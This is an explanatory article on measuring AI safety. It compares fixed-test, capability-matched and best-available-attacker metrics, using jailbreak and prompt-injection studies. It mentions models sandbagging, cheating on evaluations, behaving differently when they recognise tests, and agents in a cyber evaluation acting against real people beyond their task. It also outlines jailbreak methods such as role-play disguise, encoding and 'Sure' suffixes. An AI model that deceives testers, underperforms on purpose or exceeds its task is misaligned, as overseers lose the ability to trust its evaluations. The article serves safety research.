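# Absolute and Capability-Relative Metrics of AI Safety

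## How AI safety is measured, and why a falling failure rate can mislead

AI safety metrics measure how often an AI system does something its makers or a regulator don't want it to do. Most are failure rates, which testers calculate by running a system through many trials and dividing the number of bad outcomes by the number of trials. Developers publish these rates when they release a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, and outside organisations publish their own. A lower rate in a newer model may not be progress, because other things may have changed in the meantime, most importantly the skill of attackers.

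Suppose a company tests an old model and a new one in two ways. The first test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own safeguards. The old model fails on 10% of them and the new model on 2%. In the second test, the attacker is another AI model, chosen to be as capable as the model it attacks. The old model fails 30% of the time, and so does the new model, which faces a stronger attacker. Safety improved by the first measure but not by the second.

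The new model is safer against someone who copies last year's prompts off a forum, but someone who attacks with the best help this year's models can give succeeds just as often as before. Both figures are correct. The 2% comes from a fixed-test metric and the 30% from a matched metric, in which the attacker's strength rises with the model's. The second kind of attacker is realistic, because a company that releases a more capable model usually releases a more capable attacking tool the same day.

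The example leaves out the new model's failure rate against the old model's attacker. If that rate is 5%, the safeguards did get stronger against a given opponent, and the opponents then improved to match. If it is still 30%, the gain on the fixed set came from something much narrower, perhaps from training on those very prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can raise their scores by training against public prompts without making a model more robust. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium that runs the test, keeps its attacks private partly for this reason.

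Capability also affects how much harm a failure can do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but it may be less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

### What the tests do

A jailbreak test starts with a plainly harmful request that most models refuse, such as one for instructions to make a poison. The tester then disguises the request as a scene in a play, translates it into a rare language, encodes it, or adds a suffix that pushes the model to begin its answer with "Sure". If the model now complies, the response counts as a failure. Testers need a written rule for what counts as complying. Maple and colleagues score each response on whether it legitimises or enables the harm. They also separate the hazard (what harm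 might follow) from the attack (how the tester got the answer), because the same attack can be used for many kinds of harm.

A model can pass safety tests by being useless. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. A developer can even train a model to recognise the format of a jailbreak and refuse any request inside it, harmful or harmless.

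Red teaming is a wider activity, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Testers used to report a list of the problems they found, with a description of each. They now often report a rate as well, which needs care because the number of problems a team finds depends on how long and how cleverly it looks. Finding no problems in two days is weak evidence that a model is safe, and finding none in two months is stronger evidence.

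Deception evaluations test whether a model misleads people of its own accord. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A typical test gives the model a task and a reason to misreport the result. For example, an agent might fail to fix a program and then have to tell a manager whether it works. Researchers compare the answer with the log of what the agent did, and report the share of runs in which it misled the manager. Honest mistakes should not count, so researchers have to show that the model had the right information when it gave the wrong answer. Another hazard is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation, possibly to avoid scrutiny. If a model recognises the test, a low deception rate may describe only its behaviour in tests.

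Oversight experiments test the overseer. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models, describes oversight as covering audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents afterwards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should catch. The monitor is often itself a language model. It reads the agent's actions, its written-out reasoning, or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

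In the experiment, a person or a weaker model oversees a stronger model, and researchers arrange for some of the stronger model's work to be bad, such as a program with a hidden flaw or a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The failure rate is the share of bad work that the overseer lets through. This rate can rise even when the overseer hasn't changed, because the stronger model has become more capable.

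### Attack success rate

The most common metric in this field is the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behaviour. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed, the ASR is 6%.

Many papers count goals instead of attacks. A goal is one harmful request, and the attacker may get several tries at it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual version out. For n goals and at most K responses per goal,

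ASR = (number of goals for which at least one of the K responses passes the judge) / n.

The measured success rate depends heavily on K, the number of attempts. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts succeed about 60% of the time even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. Real attempts are rarely independent. If the new model in the opening example fails on the same 2% of prompts every time and never on the rest, repeating prompts doesn't help the attacker. If instead each prompt has a 2% chance of working on each try, 50 tries per prompt will break almost two thirds of them. A reported rate of 2% could describe either case, so the wording of a published rate matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,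 a public record of test results from a company that runs red-teaming contests, labels its figures for chemical and biological misuse "chance of a break within one attempt".

The other hidden part is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. The crudest judge searches the response for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none, so even gibberish counts as a successful attack. A more demanding scheme, StrongREJECT, gives any refusal a zero. It rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific they are and from 1 to 5 for how convincing they are, then rescales their sum to a score between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 and 3 gets (4 + 3 − 2)/8, or about 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success.

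According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. In their medical example, a new drug isn't better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. In a jailbreak study, the threat model plays the role of the survival period. It consists of the rule for success, the mix of harmful requests, and the attacker's resources and information. The company's 10% and 2% share a threat model. Its two 30% figures involve different attackers, so they can be compared only as measures of how a model fares against an equally capable attacker.

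### Errors in the detector

A judge is a detector, and so is a monitor that looks for lies or sabotage. Detectors can miss real cases or raise false alarms. For example, a detector that flags 90 of 100 dishonest transcripts and 5 of 100 honest ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Adjusting it to flag transcripts more readily raises both rates.

Even with those rates, most of the detector's flags can be wrong, because bad behaviour is usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are dishonest, the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flags are correct.

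The same errors distort a failure rate. Suppose the company's jailbreak judge catches 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If the true failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 13.5% to 6.7%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a halving. Repeated attempts make the distortion worse because every extra response is another chance for a false positive. Across 20 harmless responses with independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag at least one about 64% of the time.

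Checking a detector requires examples with known answers. AISI used a monitor to look for models cheating on its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and ran it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI then treated the monitor's counts as a lower bound on the amount of cheating.

### Rank correlation, Elo ratings and the logit

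Three more tools help in comparing safety with capability.

Rank correlation measures how closely two lists put the same items in the same order. It runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, their rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The calculation ignores the size of the gaps, so a model that is slightly safer than its neighbour counts the same as one that is far safer. With only four models, 0.8 is also weak evidence of a relationship between capability and safety.

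An Elo rating, originally from chess, is a score fitted to wins and losses so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A player rated D points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of games, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead. Researchers can treat an attacker and a defender, or an overseer and the model it oversees, as the players. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction.

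The logit of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. For p = 10% it is ln(0.1/0.9), about −2.2, and for p = 2% it is about −3.9. The logit spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, where percentages bunch up. A fall from 50% to 42% and a fall from 10% to 2% are both 8 points, but the first moves the logit by only 0.3 and the second by 1.7. The logit is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, so it can't be used directly for a test that a model passes completely.

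Elo and the logit are the same scale in different units, because a rating difference is the logit of the win rate multiplied by about 174. The company can therefore restate its puzzle in Elo points. The defender's lead grew from about 382 points to about 676 against the fixed prompts but stayed at about 147 against an equally capable attacker.

### Who relies on the numbers

Developers use results like these when deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. These documents typically commit the developer to certain protections once its models reach stated thresholds. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Buyers look at benchmarks too, and Maple and colleagues mention procurement alongside release decisions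 and regulatory reporting.

Governments also run their own tests. AISI examines leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Less is public about US testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, the federal division that assesses new models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). California is implementing its own frontier AI transparency law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to matter well beyond its borders.

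In July 2026, several safety testers described their difficulties in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had days to study a model before release, where they once had weeks. Many shared a single access point with a usage cap too low for a large test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said that models were cheating more and learning to notice evaluations, and that testers depended on companies' goodwill for access.

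Keeping the tests hard enough also costs money. Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios of "a crisis in benchmarking" and said that if every model scores 95%, the companies may have trained on the benchmark. A client asked Chris Canal's firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal estimated that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and said the Russian and North Korean governments were bidding against him. A tester can rerun an old, fixed test for little more than the price of the computing. Tests that get harder as models improve are more expensive, and testers have to rebuild them for each generation of models in less time than before.

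By October, AISI was making a similar complaint about the whole field. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI had recently paused its own riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening the agents' internet access and adding live monitoring of each run.

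## What makes a metric absolute or capability-relative

The probability that a test ends in failure is a function f(c, a, e), where c is the capability of the model under test, a is the strength of the attacker, and e is the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, computing or money. In a test without an attacker, such as most deception tests, a is the difficulty of the task.

These three variables don't fully determine a failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate also depends on how testers attack, score and sample, so it can change while the model stays the same. The notation therefore assumes one judge and one set of harmful requests throughout. It also leaves out safety training, which can make two equally capable models fail at very different rates. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling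 Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that four early models in Meta's Llama series were much harder to jailbreak than their capability scores predicted. So f best describes a series of models, such as one company's successive releases. Moving to a newer release in the series raises c and includes the effect of any safety work done on that release.

### Choosing the attacker

The three main kinds of metric all hold effort at some level e₀. They differ in how the tester chooses a.

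A fixed-test metric uses the same attacker, a₀, for every model, so it measures f(c, a₀, e₀). The attacker may be a list of saved prompts or a single attacking model. Most public safety tests work this way. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 check for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate.

A matched metric uses a rule, a = m(c), to set the attacker, and its value is f(c, m(c), e₀). The usual rule is equal capability, which keeps the capability gap (the attacker's capability minus the target's) at zero. Panfilov and colleagues measure this gap by scoring both sides on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU-Pro, and subtracting the logit of the target's score from the logit of the attacker's. If the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%, the gap is about −1.0.

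A best-available-attacker metric uses the strongest attacker that exists on the date of the test. If A(t) is that attacker's strength at time t, the metric is f(c, A(t), e₀), which depends on the date as well as the model. A company's newest and most capable model may be about as capable as the strongest attacker, in which case this metric nearly equals the matched one. The two metrics differ more for small or old models, because an attacker can use a much more capable model against them.

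### What a fixed test leaves out

Suppose attackers improve as models do, so that a changes with c. At fixed effort, the chain rule gives

df/dc = ∂f/∂c + (∂f/∂a)(da/dc).

The model term, ∂f/∂c, is the rate at which failure changes as the model becomes more capable and the attacker stays the same. The attacker term, (∂f/∂a)(da/dc), is the increase in failure from a slightly stronger attacker multiplied by the rate at which attackers improve as models do. In a fixed test, da/dc is zero, so the test measures only the model term. If the attacker is always as capable as the model, da/dc is 1. If a tester runs the best available attacker against each new release, da/dc is the rate at which attackers improve divided by the rate at which models improve, which may be more or less than 1.

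Stronger attackers normally succeed more often, so the attacker term is positive. The matched rate stays flat if the model term is negative and the same size. This always happens when failure depends only on the gap between attacker and model capability, f = g(a − c), because the attacker term is then +g′ and the model term is −g′. If a developer's models resisted attacks better each year only because they were generally smarter, their results on a fixed test would improve while their matched rate stayed the same. The matched rate would fall only if the developer's safeguards improved by more than general capability explains. Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreak success followed the gap fairly closely for most of the models they tested.

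The opening example illustrates the two terms in larger steps. The company's old and new models each fail 30% of the time against an attacker as capable as the model itself. Suppose the new model fails 5% of the time against the old model's attacker.

| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 78% |
| New model | 5% | 30% |

The 78% is an inference that assumes the new attacker raises the logit of the failure rate equally for both models. Against the old attacker, replacing the old model with the new one lowers the failure rate from 30% to 5%, a drop of 2.1 in logits. Replacing the attacker then raises the new model's rate by 2.1 logits, back to 30%. The same increase would take the old model's rate from 30% to 78%. The new model's advantage is then 2.1 logits against either attacker, but in percentage points it is 25 against the old attacker and 48 against the new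 one. Anyone who splits the percentage-point change into a model part and an attacker part therefore gets different answers depending on which they change first.

"Fixed effort" also needs a unit. If a developer halves the price of using its model, $100 buys an attacker twice as many attempts. A tester who fixes the budget in dollars would record a higher failure rate, while one who fixes the number of attempts would miss the change.

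Three other measures use the same quantities differently. Effort to break is the value of e at which the failure rate reaches a fixed level. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker spends before finding a reusable jailbreak, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) estimates the computation an attack needs to reach 50% success. A capability-adjusted score is a safety score with the part that general capability predicts removed. This guards against what *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls "safetywashing", in which ordinary capability gains pass for safety progress. Marginal risk is the risk with a system minus the risk without it, given whatever else people can already use.

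### Two senses of "absolute"

People often call a fixed-test rate absolute because it doesn't depend on anyone else's capability. But "absolute" can also mean the actual level of failure in the world, such as how often real attackers get forbidden help from a deployed model in a given month. The two can move in opposite directions because real attackers improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says both that developers have made their models more robust and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. These claims are consistent because they describe different quantities.

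A good result on a fixed test limits the model's likely failure rate on prompts like those in the test. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Applying this limit to real use requires a reason to think that real prompts are similar, since the prompts that break the model could be very rare in the test and common outside it. Kaur compared two popular jailbreak benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use. How closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks is unknown, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

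The best-available-attacker metric comes closer to the real level of failure, but it is too low if the tester doesn't know the best attack. Cryptographers have the same problem. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats security against published attacks as an upper bound on true security, which tightens as researchers find better attacks. The best-available-attacker metric also overstates failure in everyday use, because most users are not expert attackers and most don't ask for anything harmful. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model complies with a kind of harmful request by the share of real queries that are of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, complied with 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Adjusted this way, the estimates are about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries.

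An attacker can also be too strong for a test to be informative. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers those odds only to two thirds. Kaur concludes that a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test, because a good test separates safe models from unsafe ones.

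### An old model facing new attackers

Suppose a company keeps a model in service for a year without changing it. During that year, other developers release stronger open models, which anyone can download, and attackers start using them.

The model's fixed-test rate stays the same, and so does its matched rate, because an attacker as capable as the old model is no stronger than it was a year ago. But the old model is now in the top right cell of the table, where it fails 78% of the time. Only the best-available-attacker metric reflects this change. A matched metric is therefore a poor guide to when a company should retire or repair a deployed model, even though it was designed to take capability into account. Panfilov and colleagues say that companies should retest systems already in use after the release of a substantially stronger open model.

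### A model too incompetent to do harm

A model can also pass a safety test because it can't do the harmful thing. GPT-2 would pass a safety test on weapon design for this reason. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else, is a clearer example.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for sharing code. The user asked the agent for something simple, such as a comment on a post. The attacker could write posts or comments but had no other control over the site. These posts and comments told the agent to do things like delete the user's project or change the user's email address. *WASP* measured how often agents started to follow the attacker's instructions and how often they achieved the attacker's goal. Agents started to follow the instructions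 between 16% and 86% of the time and achieved the goal between 0% and 17% of the time. In the summary results, an agent running OpenAI's o1 started 86% of the time and achieved the goal 17% of the time, while one running Claude Sonnet 3.7 started 50% of the time and achieved the goal less than 4% of the time.

The overall failure rate is f = h × g, where h is the share of runs in which the attacker diverts the agent and g is the share of diverted runs that reach the attacker's goal. For Sonnet 3.7, g was about 7%. *WASP*, in its later abstract, calls this situation "security by incompetence". If a later agent were diverted just as often but finished 90% of the attacker's tasks it started, its failure rate would be 45%. The model term would then be positive, and the fixed test would show more failures as capability rose.

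Whichever of the three metrics a tester uses, they can't tell from a low f alone whether the agent resisted the attacker or got lost on the website. Separate values for h and g show which happened. The distinction matters for forecasting because developers are working hard to raise g.

Later results on the same benchmark are mixed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports success rates of 36% to 61% on the Reddit tasks and 15% to 29% on the GitLab tasks for a basic agent running various models. These figures are consistent with agents becoming more competent, but they don't establish a trend because the agent was different. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a sandbox for browser agents, reports that newer models resist WASP's fixed injections well enough that the benchmark is no longer a demanding test of a defence. Its researchers therefore wrote 12 scripts that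 carry out the attacker's GitLab goals directly. The scripts stand in for an agent that is completely hijacked and completely competent, so they test only whether the sandbox blocks the action.

### A model that recognises the test

The third difficult case is a model that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. Let r be its failure rate in real use minus its failure rate in tests. If r grows with capability, test results improve faster than real behaviour, and can improve even while real behaviour gets worse.

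Models are becoming better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

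A model that can recognize an evaluation when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted, and researchers can't rely on the model to mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of raising the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

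The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is less consistent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises one study in which openly stated awareness had little causal effect on open-weight reasoning models, and another in which it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), researchers told models that they were being evaluated. The models distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but they also deliberately underperformed slightly more. Someone who looked only at the first two behaviours would conclude that the notice made models safer.

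A stronger attacker doesn't solve this problem, because the model may still recognise a matched test as a test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each benchmark's results with a measure of how recognisable the benchmark is. Anyone who relies on an easily recognised benchmark in a safety case then has to argue separately that the model would behave the same way in use.

### When success rates are comparable

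Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own probability.

In probabilistic form, the threat model consists of a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and conditions C that cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. Testers can't observe s or D directly, so they use a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of D.

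A comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat fails the coherence condition. Their method, Generation Exploitation, repeats the harmful request while varying the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap in success rates doesn't show which method is better.

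Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the experiment with 49 responses per setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. In another experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for its best method on that model. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent effectiveness can come from the number of tries.

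Measurement can go wrong even when the underlying probabilities are comparable. In another of their examples, two systems both fail 50% of the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The judge tends to miss real failures in the first system and raise false alarms about the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) traces the problem to the success criterion by examining how red-teaming papers define harmfulness and how the differences affect their results.

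### Comparing results when the attacker changes

A matched metric seems to fail the coherence condition automatically, because C includes the attacker's resources and each model faces a different attacker.

Stating the rule for choosing the attacker can fix this. For example, the conditions could require the attacker to be a model with the same exam score as the target and no safety training, with 25 attempts at each request. The success probability is then defined the same way for every target, although the attackers differ. Similarly, when doctors prescribe a drug by body weight, patients get the same treatment even though heavier patients get larger doses.

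A matched metric can satisfy the coherence condition because Chouldechova and colleagues don't require identical procedures. In their example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, a tester needs different prompts in English and French but can use one definition of toxicity for both. A fixed test can still give an invalid comparison, for instance if the newer model has trained on the benchmark.

The rule for choosing an attacker has to be precise enough that two testers would choose the same one, and they need to settle it before they see the results. It should name the capability scale, the attack method and the budget. It should also say whether the attacking model has had its safety training removed, as Panfilov and colleagues did, because otherwise an attacker's refusal to help would look like robustness in the target. It needs to cover the case where no suitable attacker exists. Panfilov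 and colleagues could not measure the leading closed models at a capability gap of zero, because those models outscored every attacker in the study.

Even a well-stated rule for choosing an attacker may not measure capability validly, so the attacker it picks may not be the target's equal. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training might make a weak model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests.

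The rule for the best-available-attacker metric has to include a date. Results from 2025 and 2026 can show how exposed a company's newest model was in each year, but not which model has better safeguards, because the newer model faced a stronger attacker. To compare the safeguards, the tester has to retest the old model against the 2026 attacker. In that test, the company's old model would fail 78% of the time and the new one 30%.

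## Jailbreak success against fixed and improving attackers

Retesting one old model against one new attacker covers only one of the four combinations of old and new models and attackers. Measuring how jailbreak success depends on both sides requires many attackers and many targets. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings, using 22 attacking models and 29 targets. Their results can be used to estimate how the same series of models would perform against a fixed attacker and against matched attackers.

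### How the experiment worked

The attackers were open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The targets were the same models with their safety training intact, and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Removing the safety training from an attacker typically took about 1,500 harmful examples. Some of the retrained models then answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it, so the researchers trained them further on about 1,000 ordinary instructions. The retraining changed no attacker's MMLU-Pro score by more than four percentage points.

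Each attacker used four published methods. In general, the attacking model writes a prompt, sees the target's reply and a score for it, and tries to write a better prompt. PAIR, TAP and PAP send single messages, while Crescendo works towards the harmful request over a conversation.

The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Attackers had up to 25 attempts at each, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. A separate model that took no part in the attack judged whether attempts succeeded. For each pairing, the researchers kept the result of the best of the four methods, so a success rate of 70% means that one method got harmful answers to 35 of the 50 requests. Estimates from 50 requests are fairly coarse. If the true rate is 31%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 13 points in either direction.

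An inner judge provides the scores that guide an attack, and in most runs the attacking model was also the judge. When the researchers kept the attacker the same and changed the judge, success over 25 attempts hardly changed. The choice of judge mattered only when they counted just the top-ranked prompt, because better judges picked better prompts. A test that allows one attempt therefore partly measures how well the attacker chooses among its own prompts.

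### Three trends and four exceptions

More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success over all targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score (rank correlation above 0.84).

More capable models were also harder to break. The researchers compared each target's exam score with the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against it. Success fell gradually as target scores approached the strongest attacker's score, about 62%, and fell quickly above it. The fitted curve accounts for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83). The bend at that score is good evidence that the gap between attacker and target matters, because nothing else about a score of 62% is special.

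The third trend is that attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and they want developers to measure those abilities before release. This is the weakest of the three results. All the correlations were high, because models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others. A multiple-choice psychology exam also doesn't test whether a model can persuade anyone.

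The R² of 0.83 excludes the three Llama 2 models (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama 3 8B, which all resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests. Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on adversarial prompts, which may have helped it resist attacks like these. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Dropping four of 29 targets because they don't fit will raise the R². It also removes the cases in which a developer's safety work made the most difference. The result is therefore best read as applying to models that received a roughly ordinary amount of safety training.

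### Working through the curve

For every target, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the logit of the attack success rate from the capability gap δ (attacker minus target, in logits). They then took the median line across targets, leaving out the four exceptions:

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

Converting this back to a probability gives ASR = 1/(1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ)). If the attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the attacker succeeds about 31% of the time. An attacker that leads by one logit succeeds about 72% of the time, and one that trails by one logit succeeds about 7% of the time. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. An attacker needs a lead of about 0.46 logits to succeed half the time, which means scoring about 61% on the exam if the target scores 50%.

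Suppose a company releases four models in turn, which score 40%, 62%, 80% and 90%. The table shows their predicted failure rates against three kinds of attacker, based on the median curve. The strongest attacker in the experiment scored 62%, and the researchers assume a score of 89.8% for a human.

| Target's exam score | Attacker fixed at 62% | Attacker fixed at 89.8% | Attacker equal to target |
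|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 98% | 31% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% | 64% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 30% | 31% |

The company can report that it cut jailbreaks from 68% to 2% against the weaker fixed attacker, or from 98% to 30% against the stronger one. But an attacker as capable as the model it targets succeeds as often against the last model as against the first. All the apparent progress in the two fixed tests therefore comes from the models becoming more capable.

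The last column is flat because the formula depends only on the capability gap. The evidence that real models behave this way is incomplete. The researchers fitted a curve to the Qwen2.5 family, and it predicted results well for closed reasoning models that were not used in the fit. But those closed models were all more capable than every attacker, so the check covers only cases in which the attacker is less capable than the target, and the 31% at the top end of the table is an extrapolation.

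Better safeguards would lower the constant from −0.79. To cut an equally capable attacker's success rate from 31% to 10%, a developer has to lower the constant to about −2.2. Attackers would then need an extra 0.8 logits of capability to get back to 31%. The curve for the Llama 3 family lay to the right of the others for this reason.

Success also depends on the attack method. TAP did best when the target was much more capable than the attacker. PAIR and TAP generally beat PAP and Crescendo with the same number of queries, although PAP and Crescendo did better against the more robust targets. Stronger methods made the curve steeper and moved it to the left, so attackers could succeed against targets further ahead of them. A new method could therefore raise the 31% without any change in either model.

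### The forecast for human red-teamers

If the attacker is a person, the attacker's capability stays roughly constant while targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues set the human at 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, which is 2.18 in logits. A target that scores 0.95 is at 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. The curve gives

1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12,

or a success rate of about 11%. Against a target at 0.99 it would be below 1%. The researchers conclude that manual red teaming will lose its force once models pass human ability, and that testers will have to rely on automated attackers.

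The forecast models a human attacker as a language model with a high exam score, four methods and 25 tries. Real attackers learn as they go, and someone who finds a trick that works for one harmful request will try it on the next. The researchers list this among their limitations. People can also use AI models to help them, in which case the human attacker's ability isn't fixed. The forecast is more convincing for a lone tester working by hand for an afternoon than for a motivated group with the latest tools.

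### A much weaker correlation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks. The R² is 0.097, so on these figures capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness, compared with 83% in the pairings experiment.

The attacks came from a public contest that AISI and Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, for example by leaking another patient's medical records. The contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios and offered more than $170,000 in prizes. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7%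 for direct requests.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when tested with ten. Capability was a poor guide to robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness, while GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack.

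In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on jailbreaks at AISI, said people once expected smarter models to understand when someone was trying to misuse them. He acknowledged a slight trend in that direction but said that effort and investment had driven most of the improvement. His main evidence was a pair of models released six months apart. AISI's experts took ten minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours to jailbreak the second.

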